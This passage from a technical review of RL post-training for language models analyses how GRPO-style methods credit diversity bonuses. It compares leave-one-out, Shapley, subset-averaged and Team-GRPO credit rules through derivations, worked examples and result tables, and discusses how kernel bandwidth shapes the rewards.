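| Leave-one-out shares | 0.40 | 2.16 | −0.84 |
| Shapley shares | 0.75 | 1.61 | −0.96 |

Leave-one-out shares give each copy of the common solution only 40% of its ordinary advantage, even though that solution is correct. Shapley shares still favour the unusual solution but preserve more of the reward for correct answers.

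Calculating exact Shapley credits for m correct responses requires the value of all 2^m subsets, which means 256 subsets for eight responses but about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* describes an estimator for larger groups.

1. It puts the correct responses in a random order.
2. It adds them one at a time and records how much each raises the team value.
3. It repeats this for P random orders and averages each response's contributions.

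On average, the estimate equals the exact credit, because the random orders produce each subset with the right probability. The contributions in any one order add up to the full team value, so the estimated credits do too. The estimator updates a factorisation of the matrix after every addition instead of recalculating each determinant from scratch, and takes about P × m³ operations in total.

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* also derives a bound on how many orders are enough. With 64 correct responses and η = 1, about 750 orders are guaranteed to keep every credit within 0.05 of its exact value with 95% probability. That takes roughly 200 million operations, which is little computation compared with generating 64 long solutions.

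### GCPO's results

*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics with eight responses per prompt. These groups were small enough to use exact Shapley credits. Each training step took 320.6 seconds with GCPO, compared with 316.9 with GRPO. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks and on three science and general knowledge benchmarks.

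| Method | 1.7B, mathematics | 4B, mathematics | 4B, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4 | 30.7 | 41.4 |
| GRPO | 28.4 | 39.3 | 63.0 |
| DQO | 32.9 | 44.4 | 64.3 |
| GCPO | 35.3 | 46.9 | 67.6 |

GCPO also solved more problems when given repeated attempts. For the 1.7B model, average pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks was 58.3%, compared with 52.9% for DQO and 51.0% for GRPO.

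The lead over GRPO is less certain than it looks. About four fifths of the 7.6-point difference at 4B comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* describes its AIME scores as averages over 16 attempts per problem. But the scores for GRPO and the untrained models, unlike those for DQO and GCPO, all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, as if each problem had been attempted only once. The standard error of a score from 30 single attempts can be as high as 9 points. The labels are also inconsistent, because GCPO's score of 49.0 on AIME 2025 matches its pass@1 in the ablations (49.02), not its average over 16 attempts (45.46).

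The results against DQO are more consistent, with GCPO ahead on every mathematics benchmark at both sizes. However, the two methods differ in how they combine diversity with correctness as well as in their credit rules. The runs also used verifier rewards, and Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues had found that DQO learned to add irrelevant text when trained with such rewards. DQO may therefore have been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to leave-one-out credit.

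The ablations change one part of GCPO at a time, using the 4B model and AIME 2025. A separate language model rated diversity from 0 to 10.

| Version | Pass@1 | Average over 16 attempts | Pass@16 | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GCPO | 49.02 | 45.46 | 66.47 | 2.58 |
| Leave-one-out credit instead of Shapley | 48.23 | 44.50 | 64.05 | 2.17 |
| Without the determinant | 46.95 | 43.25 | 62.84 | 1.92 |

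Shapley credit raised pass@1 by 0.79 points, about a quarter of the 3.3 points that one of the 30 problems is worth. The average over 16 attempts rose by 0.96 points, or about five more correct answers out of 480, but random sampling alone gives each such average a standard error of up to 2.3 points. All four measures favour Shapley credit, but they aren't independent confirmations because they come from the same two trained models and the same 30 problems. Confirming such a small difference would take repeated training runs and a larger test.

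Removing the determinant lowered pass@1 by about two points, which is also less than one problem, and reduced rated diversity the most. This fits the argument for scoring the whole group, but the evidence has the same limits.

### Comparing several groups

A shared bonus cancels only if GRPO compares responses from a single group. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid the cancellation by sampling several groups for the same prompt. They developed their method, SGRPO, for models that design molecules and proteins. It compares each group's diversity score D_g with the average for the other groups:

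A_g = D_g − average score of the other groups.

SGRPO then divides the difference unequally within the group. Response i receives a diversity reward of

D_g + A_g (w_i − 1),

where the weights w_i average 1, so the group's mean reward remains D_g. The weights depend on leave-one-out credits. In a group with above-average diversity, the responses that contribute most get the largest weights and so the largest share of the gain. In a group with below-average diversity, the responses that contribute least get the largest weights and take most of the loss.

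For example, suppose one group contains three Lisbons and one Kyoto, with a mean pairwise distance of 0.5, and another contains four unrelated cities, with a mean distance of 1. If the weights' temperature setting is 1, each Lisbon gets a reward of 0.35 and Kyoto gets 0.94. All four members of the other group get 1. SGRPO adds a quality reward and subtracts the mean over both groups. The mean diversity reward is 0.75, so Kyoto's is above average even though the rest of its group is repetitive.

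Rewarding groups of responses doesn't require more samples than GRPO with a large group. In their small-molecule experiment, Ye and colleagues split 512 candidates into eight groups of 64 and gave GRPO the same total. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise difference between chemical fingerprints for small molecules and between amino-acid sequences for proteins.

Each trained model was evaluated at several sampling settings and scored by the area under the curve of its best combinations of quality and diversity. For protein design, this area was 0.369 with SGRPO and 0.214 with GRPO. For molecules designed to fit a given protein, it was 0.063 with SGRPO, 0.010 with GRPO and 0.022 with the best alternative diversity method. For small molecules without a target, SGRPO scored 0.076 and another diversity method scored 0.077, with overlapping confidence intervals. The intervals reflect variation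 from repeated sampling of the trained models, but not variation between training runs.

In an ablation on small molecules, comparing groups without dividing the score by contribution gave a better combination of quality and diversity than the quality reward alone. Dividing the score by contribution improved this combination further. So a shared bonus can work as long as there is another group to compare it with.

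Ye and colleagues show that subtracting the other groups' average leaves the gradient of expected diversity correct, because those groups are independent of the responses being rewarded. Unequal weights w_i add a term whose average generally isn't zero, so the full method doesn't follow that gradient exactly. The term disappears when the weights are equal. The method's success in biology suggests that this distortion can help, but no comparable test on ordinary text responses supports that yet.

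### Averaging over subsets

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) samples eight responses and scores all 70 possible subsets of four. It subtracts the average of the 70 scores from each subset's score, then credits each response with the average result for the subsets that contain it. Each response belongs to 35 subsets, so the effects of the other responses on its credit partly average out.

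The same procedure works with the log-determinant score. The group with three Lisbons and a Kyoto has four subsets of three. One contains only Lisbons and scores log 4 = 1.39. The other three each contain two Lisbons and the Kyoto and score log 6 = 1.79, so the average over all four is 1.69. Kyoto appears only in the higher-scoring subsets and gets a credit of 0.10. Each Lisbon appears in the lower-scoring subset and two of the others, so its credit is −0.03.

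Orney and colleagues use another language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, rather than embeddings. It sorts the eight responses into clusters by reasoning strategy, and a subset's score is its average reward times the number of clusters it covers, divided by four. The clustering takes only one request to Qwen per prompt, and scoring 70 subsets afterward takes almost no compute.

The Poly-EPO paper reports training Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems with Poly-EPO, GRPO, and GRPO plus a bonus for responses in small clusters. Poly-EPO gained more from repeated attempts, improving pass@k by up to 20%. On some benchmarks, the original Qwen3-4B-Base overtook both GRPO versions at 32 attempts. In separate tests on multiplication and on polynomial problems with infinitely many valid answers, a smaller model trained with Poly-EPO found more than five times as many distinct successful strategies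 as one trained with GRPO.

These results support the complete method but don't isolate the effect of averaging over subsets. Poly-EPO also multiplies reward by diversity, while the GRPO version with a bonus adds them, so either difference could explain the gap. On the mathematics training problems, the judge that measured the variety of strategies also supplied the training signal. Pass@k is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on that judge.

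### Does a group objective rule out leave-one-out credit?

Orney and colleagues state that their framework, set reinforcement learning, does not allow leave-one-out estimators. They require every response in a set to receive the same signal, which is the set's score minus a baseline that does not depend on any response in the set. Leave-one-out credit breaks this rule because it subtracts a different amount for each response. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues use leave-one-out credit in DQO and state that its gradient is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

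The mathematics supports Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues. A policy-gradient update multiplies each response's credit by the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. The average of that gradient over all possible responses is

sum of π(y) ∇log π(y) = sum of ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The leave-one-out baseline doesn't depend on response i, so multiplying it by response i's gradient also gives zero on average, and subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. Orney and colleagues rely on this same fact in their own proof, where they drop every term in which a subset's score multiplies the gradient of a response outside that subset.

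Their rule therefore defines set reinforcement learning, but optimising a set-level score doesn't require it. Even when all responses in a subset get equal credit, their credit in the final update can still differ. In the example above, the Kyoto response gets 0.10 and each Lisbon response gets −0.03.

The two methods are closely related. If each subset contains all but one of the K responses, averaging over subsets gives the leave-one-out credit minus its group mean, divided by K − 1. In the Lisbon example, subtracting the mean from the leave-one-out log-determinant credits gives 0.30 for Kyoto and −0.10 for each Lisbon, three times the credits from subsets of three. Smaller subsets, such as those of four out of eight in Poly-EPO, change more than the scale of the credits because they reward variety among four responses instead of seven or eight.

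## What subtracting the group mean does to a diversity reward

Leave-one-out credit gives the correct average gradient, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward before using it. Gao and colleagues prove that this subtraction changes what the policy learns whenever a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group.

### Effects on the rest of the group

With an ordinary reward, such as a verifier reward, subtracting the mean is harmless. The rewards of the other responses don't depend on response i, so their average drops out of the expected update and only reduces noise. GRPO's mean also includes the reward of response i itself, but that only shrinks the advantage by a constant factor:

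r_i − mean of all K rewards = (K − 1)/K × (r_i − mean of the other K − 1 rewards).

With a diversity reward, the other responses' rewards do depend on response i. Suppose each response gets a bonus equal to its mean distance from the rest of its group, and three of four responses recommend Lisbon. If the fourth does too, every bonus is 0. If it recommends Kyoto, its own bonus is 1, and each Lisbon response's bonus rises to 1/3 because one of the three others now differs from it. Kyoto therefore adds 2 to the group's total, half of it through the Lisbon responses' bonuses. But GRPO compares Kyoto's bonus with the average of the others, so the increase in their bonuses reduces Kyoto's lead to 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

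Gao and colleagues generalise this with two quantities. Let own(y) be the reward that response y can expect for itself, and let ext(y), its externality, be the total reward that the other K − 1 responses can expect when y is in their group. A training method multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by some weight and averages over the policy's responses. Apart from a positive factor that only changes the step size, the weights are:

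| Update | Weight on response y |
|---|---|
| True gradient of the group's mean reward | own(y) + ext(y) |
| REINFORCE, a basic method with no group baseline | own(y) |
| GRPO | own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1) |

The true gradient includes both terms because a response can change the group's total through its own reward and the other responses' rewards. REINFORCE uses only the response's own reward. GRPO also subtracts the average of the other K − 1 rewards, and the part of that average that depends on y is ext(y)/(K − 1). For an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y, so it has no effect and all three updates point in the same direction.

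GRPO in effect scores each response by how far its reward is above or below the average of the others, and these differences add up to zero over the group. Gao and colleagues therefore call it a tournament. They compare it to natural selection in a small population, where an individual can gain by harming its rivals.

A designer may want to credit each response only for its own reward, treating the rest of the group as fixed, rather than follow the true gradient of the group's reward. That would give externalities a weight of 0. GRPO gives them a negative weight for every K, so it doesn't match this goal either.

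### How much of a distance bonus survives

For the mean-distance bonus, a response's externality varies exactly as its own bonus does, because the distance between two responses counts equally in both of their bonuses. The true gradient therefore counts the bonus twice, while GRPO counts it 1 − 1/(K − 1) times. The share that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1)).

| Group size K | Share of the bonus that survives | Multiplier that restores it |
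|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| 8 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| 16 | 7/15 | 15/7 |

With two responses, both get the same bonus because it depends only on the distance between them, so subtracting the group mean cancels it. The surviving share rises with K but stays below one half, the share that REINFORCE retains. Bonuses that depend on more than two responses at once lose more. A bonus that depends on m responses keeps a share of (K − m)/(m(K − 1)), which is always less than a third for a three-way bonus.

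### When a larger weight repairs the loss

A bonus is symmetric if each pair of responses contributes equally to the rewards of both its members. Multiplying the weight of such a bonus by the number in the last column gives the correct expected update. Researchers who chose the weight by trial and error with K = 4 or more may have compensated for the loss without knowing it. But the effect of a given weight depends on the group size. Going from K = 4 to K = 8, for example, strengthens the same bonus by a factor of 9/7.

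A larger weight isn't a complete repair when quality multiplies distance, as in a method called DARLING. A pair of different answers then earns more for the better answer than for the worse one. With K = 2, the GRPO advantage of response 1, before any division by the standard deviation, is

½ × (q_1 − q_2) × (1 + λd),

where q is quality, d is the distance between the two responses and λ is the weight of diversity. Two different answers of equal quality get an advantage of 0, and so do two copies of the same answer. Raising λ makes matters worse, because it enlarges the advantage of the better answer most when the two answers differ most.

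In larger groups, some of the diversity incentive survives, but GRPO also keeps this extra contest over quality, which the true gradient doesn't contain. No value of λ can both remove the contest and restore the incentive. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for graded quality and cosine distance. With the best λ from a grid, GRPO reached 11% of the attainable group reward at K = 2, 89% at K = 4 and 96% at K = 8. With the default λ, it reached 0.3%, 61% and 70%. At K = 8, tuning λ therefore recovers most of the reward lost with the default.

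### Team-GRPO

The correction proposed by Gao and colleagues, Team-GRPO, gives response i the advantage

A_i = R(group) − K/(K − 1) × R(group without i),

where R is the total reward of a set of responses, calculated as if that set were the whole group. This equals K times the change in the group's mean reward when response i joins. It is therefore a form of leave-one-out credit that covers the whole reward, including correctness, instead of only the diversity score.

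In the group with three Lisbons and a Kyoto, the bonuses add up to 2. Removing Kyoto leaves a total of 0, so its advantage is 2 − 4/3 × 0 = 2. Removing one Lisbon leaves a total of 2, so each Lisbon's advantage is 2 − 4/3 × 2 = −0.67. When GRPO's advantages are scaled so that the two methods agree on ordinary rewards, Kyoto gets 0.67 and each Lisbon gets −0.22, exactly a third as much.

For pairwise rewards, Team-GRPO only has to delete a row and a column from the matrix of distances or similarities, so it needs no more encoder calls. With K = 2, removing one response leaves no pair to measure, so Team-GRPO replaces the second term with a prediction of the pair's total reward, based on the remaining response and the rest of the batch. The average update stays correct because the prediction doesn't depend on the response that receives the advantage.

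Team-GRPO's updates are noisier. In an exact calculation for a simple diversity bonus, their variance was 5.3 times that of updates using a standard baseline (the mean of the other rewards) for K = 3, and 1.1 to 2.1 times for K = 4, 8 and 16. Using more prompts per step reduces this noise but not GRPO's bias.

### Predicting where training ends

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B with prompts that offer four options and ask for a single letter. The policy consists of the probabilities of the four letters, which the researchers could read directly from the model instead of estimating from samples. Each response earns the reward for its option (1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0) plus λ times the share of the other responses that chose a different letter.

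Training should stop when all the options still in use have the same value of

f(y) + λw(1 − π(y)),

where f(y) is the option's reward and w is 2 for Team-GRPO, 1 for REINFORCE and (K − 2)/(K − 1) for GRPO. The table compares the predicted probabilities of the four options with those after 500 training steps.

| Method | K | λ | Predicted (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 1 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 |
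| GRPO | 4 | 1 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0 | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 1 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0 | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0 |
| REINFORCE | 4 | 1 | 75.0, 25.0, 0, 0 | 75.0, 24.8, 0.2, 0 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 1 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.2, 28.8, 13.6, 4.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 3 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7 | 53.8, 28.6, 13.0, 4.6 |

With K = 2, GRPO still put all the probability on the best option when λ was 5. With K = 4, tripling λ made GRPO's policy almost identical to Team-GRPO's, as the multiplier predicts. In each of the 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the absolute differences between predicted and trained probabilities added up to at most 0.018.

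These runs made one update per batch, while practical GRPO often makes several and clips large changes in probability. Gao and colleagues prove that clipping doesn't change where training can settle. In simulations with up to eight passes over each batch, the policies differed from the predictions by at most 0.074 in total. The predictions for GRPO and Team-GRPO differ by at least 0.50, so this error is too small to affect the comparison.

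### Matching the spread of human opinion

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions and each question's distribution of answers in many countries. Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. The reward for an answer is twice the share of that country's respondents who chose it, minus the share of the group's other responses that gave the same answer. The expected reward is highest when the model reproduces the country's distribution.

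Training used 32,372 combinations of question and country, with 256 responses per step for 200 steps. The test used 510 new questions. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey's. The untrained model's error is 0.197.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Poly-EPO, averaged over pairs | cannot run | 0.078 | 0.074 |
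| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With K = 2, GRPO made the model much worse than it was before training. If two responses agree, both lose the same amount for repetition, so subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty and leaves only the incentive to give the most popular answer. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the model's samples gave the same answer.

With four or eight responses, GRPO did slightly better than the untrained model, but its error was still more than twice that of Team-GRPO. REINFORCE, which has the same expected update for every K, reached 0.131. Poly-EPO did about as well as Team-GRPO where it could run. Gao and colleagues had predicted this, since averaging over subsets estimates the same gradient. So the advantage comes from the gradient and isn't unique to their formula, although Team-GRPO also works with two responses per prompt.

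### Open-ended prompts

The third experiment is closest to a reward based on embeddings. Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 prompts from real conversations, with a reward of quality × (1 + 2 × mean embedding distance to the other responses). They tested on 400 prompts from NoveltyBench, with ten samples each. The benchmark groups equivalent answers and counts the distinct ones. It also calculates a utility score, which adds up the quality of new answers and gives less weight to later samples.

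| Model | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

The results are averages over three training runs for each method and group size. GRPO produced the best single answers but fewer distinct ones. When asked for a random prime number below 50, the K = 2 GRPO model chose 23 in seven of ten samples, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. Team-GRPO raised quality and mostly preserved the untrained model's variety, with the number of distinct answers rising only from 4.33 to about 4.55.

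Raising λ from 0.25 to 2 at K = 2 lowered the mean embedding distance in GRPO's training groups from 0.193 to 0.147, which is consistent with the formula for quality-weighted distance. Under Team-GRPO, the same change raised it from 0.166 to 0.249.

The training reward and the benchmark's quality scores come from related models, so Team-GRPO could be exploiting shared biases. Gao and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5.5 group and score answers to 100 of the prompts. Team-GRPO again beat GRPO, by 0.61 points of utility at K = 2 and by 0.26 at K = 8. Team-GRPO also stayed ahead when they compared models that had moved equally far from the untrained model.

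None of these three experiments covers mathematical reasoning with a verifier, or a reward based on a determinant or the Vendi score. The algebra still applies to those rewards, but the size of the effect may differ. The experiments also leave out the KL penalty, which would limit how far GRPO could collapse.

### Leave-one-out credits after centring

The loss of more than half the bonus occurs when the bonus is a response's raw mean distance. It doesn't occur with leave-one-out credits, which already include the response's effect on the rest of the group. Leave-one-out credits computed from mean pairwise distance add up to zero, so subtracting their mean changes nothing.

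Log-determinant credits don't add up to zero, but centring them has a simple effect. Write V(group) for the score of the full group. It appears in every credit, so subtracting the mean removes it and leaves

average of V(group without j) over all j − V(group without i).

The last term doesn't depend on response i, so it drops out of the expected update, leaving only the scores of groups with K − 1 members. Centred leave-one-out credits therefore follow the gradient of the expected score for groups of K − 1 responses instead of K. Centring also multiplies the expected update from ordinary rewards by (K − 1)/K, so reward and diversity are balanced exactly as in the objective for the smaller group. This holds for any set-level score, including the Vendi score.

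This weakens the log-determinant incentive by an amount that is easiest to see when a policy has almost collapsed to one answer. With a ridge of 1, replacing one of n identical responses with an unrelated answer raises the score by log(2n/(n + 1)). With K = 4, centring reduces the effective group size from four to three and the gain from log(8/5) = 0.47 to log(6/4) = 0.41, so 86% of it remains. With K = 8, 97% remains. With K = 2, the effective group has one member and none of the gain remains, because removing either response leaves a single response with the same score, so the two credits are equal and cancel.

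### Where four methods add their credit

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues add the DQO credit to the reward. If GRPO then centres the sum, as their formula suggests, DQO with four responses optimises the objective for groups of three. If their code adds the credit after centring, DQO optimises the diversity of all four. The order matters only in the mathematics runs, since the other tasks use PPO, whose baseline doesn't depend on the other responses in the group.

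DQO trained with two responses per prompt (K = 2) had a distinct-4 score of 0.40 and a pass@10 of 90.3% on GSM8K, compared with 0.32 and 87.9% for GRPO. Subtracting the group mean would have cancelled the diversity credit at K = 2, so these results suggest that DQO adds the credit after the subtraction. But reward-only training with two responses may also preserve some variety, and one run per setting is weak evidence.

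SetPO is clearer. Li and colleagues add the leave-one-out credits to the finished advantages without centring them. Each credit times K equals the Team-GRPO advantage for SetPO's diversity score, so the expected diversity gradient is correct for the full group. Centring would make little difference. With three Lisbon answers and one Kyoto answer, the credits are −0.11 for each Lisbon answer and 0.31 for the Kyoto answer, which sum to only −0.03.

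GCPO redistributes a fixed total reward before centring, so an unusual solution can gain only what the other correct responses lose. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* proves that this redistribution leaves the expected average reward unchanged. The true gradient of that average depends only on accuracy, so Team-GRPO would remove GCPO's diversity incentive.

GRPO keeps the incentive because it favours responses that do better than the rest of their group. Gao and colleagues show that, when a reward's total is fixed, GRPO multiplies a response's own incentive by K/(K − 1), or 8/7 with eight responses. The same factor applies to GCPO's redistribution. GCPO's diversity incentive therefore comes from competition over a fixed reward, although *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* presents the method as cooperation in place of competition. The incentive still favours rare correct solutions over common ones, but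 only in groups with at least three correct responses, because two correct responses always receive equal shares.

TJPO, the method from *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, standardises its diversity credits separately from the task rewards. This cancels any constant scale factor, so the pairwise version can use raw mean distances without losing any of the bonus. With the same distances, ordinary GRPO would keep only 3/7 of the bonus at K = 8.

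### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, doesn't fix the problem caused by subtracting the mean. With K = 2, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, and a symmetric bonus has already cancelled from that difference. On GlobalOpinionQA, GRPO's error with the division was 0.508 at K = 2 and 0.207 at K = 4, slightly higher than without it.

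Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect when all the responses are correct, because the verifier rewards are then equal and any variation comes from diversity. Suppose three of four correct proofs are copies of each other and the fourth is different, and each proof's reward is 1 plus 0.01 times its log-determinant credit. The different proof's reward is only 0.004 higher than each copy's, but after the division its advantage is 1.73 and each copy's is −0.58. If two of the four proofs were wrong, the standard deviation would be about 0.5, and the division would turn the same 0.004 difference into about 0.008.

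*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents this effect as a benefit because it lets training continue on groups that would otherwise give no signal. The paper's reward measures variety within each response's text instead of comparing responses, but the same argument about equal rewards applies.

In their tests on six tasks, adding the diversity reward to GRPO lowered average accuracy from 72.8% to 72.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and raised it from 74.9% to 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training also included groups with unequal rewards, so these averages don't isolate the effect of restoring a signal to groups whose responses all received the same reward.

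The same mechanism can let the bonus dominate as a model improves, because more of its groups are entirely correct and a bonus with a fixed weight then has more influence on training. The division also enlarges differences that don't matter. If all four proofs are paraphrases and the encoder places one slightly further from the others because of its punctuation, that proof can still get an advantage of 1.73. In a group where every answer is wrong, the most unusual wrong answer can get an equally large advantage.

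GCPO avoids this last problem by giving wrong responses no reward, but its all-correct groups still have the first problem. If a group has three identical correct solutions and one unrelated correct solution, GCPO gives each copy a reward of 0.89 and the unrelated solution 1.33. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages of −0.58 and 1.73. The advantages would be almost the same if the three solutions were only close paraphrases.

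TJPO limits the diversity bonus by giving it a weight of 0.3, but the separate division still enlarges small differences. If one of eight attempts differs from seven identical ones, its standardised credit is 2.65, which adds 0.79 to its advantage. In a group with a single success, each failed attempt has a task advantage of −0.38. An unusual failure can therefore have a total advantage of about 0.41, and training makes that failure more likely unless the method's step-level advantages offset this. This may help exploration on a hard task, but it also reinforces failures that are unusual without being useful.

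SetPO keeps the bonus small because it adds the credits after dividing by the standard deviation. In the example with three copies and one different proof, a weight of 0.05 gives the different proof an advantage of 0.016 and each copy −0.006. These advantages are about a hundred times smaller than those from standard GRPO, which divides the combined reward by its standard deviation.

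## Kernel shape, bandwidth and regularisation

The worked examples so far measured the similarity of two responses by the dot product of their embeddings. The most common alternative is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends on the distance between two embeddings x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2h²)).

The bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity, so

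k = exp(−(1 − c)/h²).

Both kernels therefore use the same information, and the Gaussian kernel only puts the cosines on a new scale.

| Cosine similarity | h = 0.3 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 0 | below 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Under the dot product, two answers with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are close paraphrases. A kernel with a bandwidth of 0.3 gives them a lower similarity than a kernel with a bandwidth of 1 gives two unrelated answers.

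### The two limits

A very small or very large bandwidth h stops the reward from distinguishing responses by meaning. As h shrinks towards 0, every similarity between different embeddings goes to 0. The similarity matrix S of a group without exact repeats becomes the identity matrix, so four paraphrases get the same top score as four different cities. As h grows, every similarity goes to 1, and any group is scored like copies of one answer. The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng goes to K as h shrinks and to 1 as h grows.

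This example applies the log-determinant score, with a ridge of 1, to two groups of four answers. Group A contains two unrelated answers, each appearing twice. Group B contains four answers with a cosine similarity of 1/3 between every pair.

| Kernel | Four copies | Group A | Group B | Four unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.61 | 2.20 | 2.63 | 2.77 |
| Gaussian, h = 0.3 | 1.61 | 2.20 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
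| Gaussian, h = 1 | 1.61 | 2.14 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
| Gaussian, h = 3 | 1.61 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.84 |

With h = 3, groups A and B almost tie, as they do under mean pairwise distance. This is no coincidence. For large h, 1 − k is approximately (1 − c)/h², and the log-determinant score becomes

log(K + 1) + K(K − 1)/((K + 1)h²) × D,

where D is the mean pairwise cosine distance. A wide Gaussian kernel thus turns the determinant back into the average it was meant to replace, and the clustering objection returns with it.

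With the dot product, the log-determinant score can rank duplicates above distinct answers, and a narrower kernel can correct this. The travel recommendations on a quarter circle from practical to poetic span only two directions, so two copies at each end scored higher (2.20) than four evenly spaced answers (2.11). A Gaussian kernel gives any set of distinct embeddings a nonzero determinant. With a bandwidth of h = 0.5, the evenly spaced answers score 2.50 and the two clusters still score 2.20. The order reverses at a bandwidth just under 0.9, so the clusters still score higher at h = 1.

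If a method standardises its diversity credits, the signal doesn't fade gradually as the kernel becomes very wide or very narrow, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges whatever small differences remain. A response's credit then depends on its average distance from the others when the kernel is wide, and almost entirely on its distance from its nearest neighbour when the kernel is very narrow.

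### Rewards that count exact repeats

Some methods work at the zero-bandwidth limit on purpose. Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, introduce GAPO, which trains a model to pick one item from a list without favouring any. If the list has L items and a share f of the group's valid picks name the same item as response i, that response earns

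1 − (f − 1/L).

An invalid pick earns −1. If the list has eight countries and five of eight responses pick Japan, each of those five earns 0.5, while a response that picks a country no other response picked earns 1. When all K picks are valid, 1 − f, where f is the share of the group making the same pick, equals (K − 1)/K times a response's mean distance from the rest of its group, with identical picks at distance 0 and all others at distance 1. GAPO's reward is therefore the ordinary distance bonus with an exact-match kernel. GRPO weakens this bonus, but that shouldn't change where training ends here, because all the valid items are equally good.

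Anschel and colleagues tested models on ten lists of eight items from categories absent from training. They measured how far the model's choices were from a uniform distribution with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two match. Training lowered the divergence from 0.31 to 0.09 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.43 to 0.06 for a 32-billion-parameter one. When asked 500 times for an item from an open category, such as a city or a celebrity, the larger model gave an average of 147 different answers after training, up from 24 before.

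Exact matching works because these answers are a few words long. Two proofs are almost never identical word for word, so every proof in a group would earn the same bonus and GRPO would cancel it. The effect of training can still carry over to longer text. Across eight short writing tasks, the mean embedding distance between the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41, although the reward had counted only picks from lists.

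### Kernel tests at bandwidth 1

Two training methods based on determinants, DQO and GCPO, have compared the Gaussian kernel with the dot product. Both used only h = 1. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report these results for DQO:

| Task and diversity weight | Kernel | Distinct-4 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 1 | Dot product | 0.69 | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| Dolly, 1 | Gaussian | 0.72 | 6.45 | 8.61 |
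| Dolly, 2 | Dot product | 0.82 | 6.41 | 8.69 |
| Dolly, 2 | Gaussian | 0.79 | 6.12 | 8.64 |

On GSM8K with a weight of 1, the Gaussian kernel gave a pass@1 of 77.1% and a pass@10 of 90.9%, while the dot product gave 76.3% and 91.2%. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that DQO is robust to the choice of kernel.

At this bandwidth the two kernels give nearly the same reward, apart from scale. Replacing four copies of an answer with four unrelated answers raises the score by 0.99 with the Gaussian kernel and 1.16 with the dot product. Group A gets 53% of that increase with the Gaussian kernel and 51% with the dot product, and group B gets 85% and 88% respectively. Using h = 0.3 would have been a much harder test of robustness.

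The Vendi score is more sensitive, because unrelated answers keep a similarity of 0.37 when h = 1. This lowers the score of four mutually unrelated answers from 4 to 3.4, and that of 32 such answers from 32 to 16. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), which measures the diversity of up to 32 responses per question, also finds that a Gaussian kernel compresses the scale, though higher scores still mean more variety.

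*Breaking Winner-Takes-All* tested four kernels in GCPO, with a 4-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025.

| Kernel | Pass@1 | Average over 16 attempts | Pass@16 | Rated diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 49.02 | 45.46 | 66.47 | 2.58 |
| Gaussian, h = 1 | 48.85 | 45.24 | 66.73 | 2.64 |
| Laplacian, scale 1 | 48.40 | 44.88 | 66.32 | 2.56 |
| Polynomial, (c + 0.5)² | 48.62 | 45.02 | 66.55 | 2.61 |

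The differences in pass@1 are at most 0.62 points, again much less than one problem is worth.

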